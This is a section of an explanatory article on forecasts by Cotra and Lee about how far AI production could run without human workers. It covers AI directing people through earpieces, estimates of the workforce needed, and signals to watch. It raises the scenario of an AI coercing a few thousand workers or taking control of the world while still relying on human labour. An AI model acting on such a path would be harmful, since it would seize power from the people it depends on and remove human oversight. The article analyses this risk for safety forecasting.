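### People with cameras and earpieces

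Cotra also describes a weaker milestone, in which AI still needs human bodies but not human expertise. People would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell them what to do with their hands. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people it would take to keep AI production running. Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough if millions of robots did most of the work. Lee thinks it would take closer to tens of millions, because the remaining tasks are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, somebody has to be at that mine. Suppose AI production relied on 10,000 mines, power plants and factories, each of which needed one person on hand at all hours. With eight-hour shifts, that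 would take at least 30,000 people, even if most of them had almost nothing to do.

Both numbers are guesses. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agreed. His figure for a society run by AI is about the same, so they disagree about how much automation would reduce the number. Cotra thinks the difference matters for safety because an AI that needed only a few thousand people might be able to coerce them or find enough volunteers. She also accepts that AI could take control of the world while still relying on people for physical work.

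The larger system would still contain people at this stage, as the second step of the case against full autonomy requires. But the AI would direct them, and they could influence it only by refusing to work, so they would not be operators.

### What would change each forecast

Asked what they would watch over the next two or three years, Cotra and Lee named several developments.

| Development | Effect on the forecast |
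|---|---|
| The number of humanoid robots rises rapidly, even if they are not very good | Lee would expect self-sufficiency sooner |
| Humanoids become cheap and easy to repair faster than he expects | Lee would expect it sooner |
| Robotics advances quickly, but makers produce few humanoids | Lee would conclude that people still have an essential role |
| General-purpose robot control stops improving | Cotra would expect the robot route to take longer |
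| Robots of any kind fail to take over more of the steps in AI production | Cotra would expect slower progress |

Cotra also wants to know why robot hands are still poor. It would be a worse sign for her forecast if nobody knows how to build a good one than if good ones can be built but are too expensive to sell.

Humanoid shipments in 2026 partly meet Lee's first condition, since output grew more than fivefold in a year by IDC's count. But he watches humanoids because they could take over a growing share of human jobs, and most of the growth so far has been in parks and shops. Factory deployments in 2027 will be a better test, especially if makers publish how often the robots break down.

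Cotra mainly asks for a map of AI production that records what people and robots do at each step, from the power plant to the chip factory. Researchers could use it to estimate how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems, and repeat the estimate every year.
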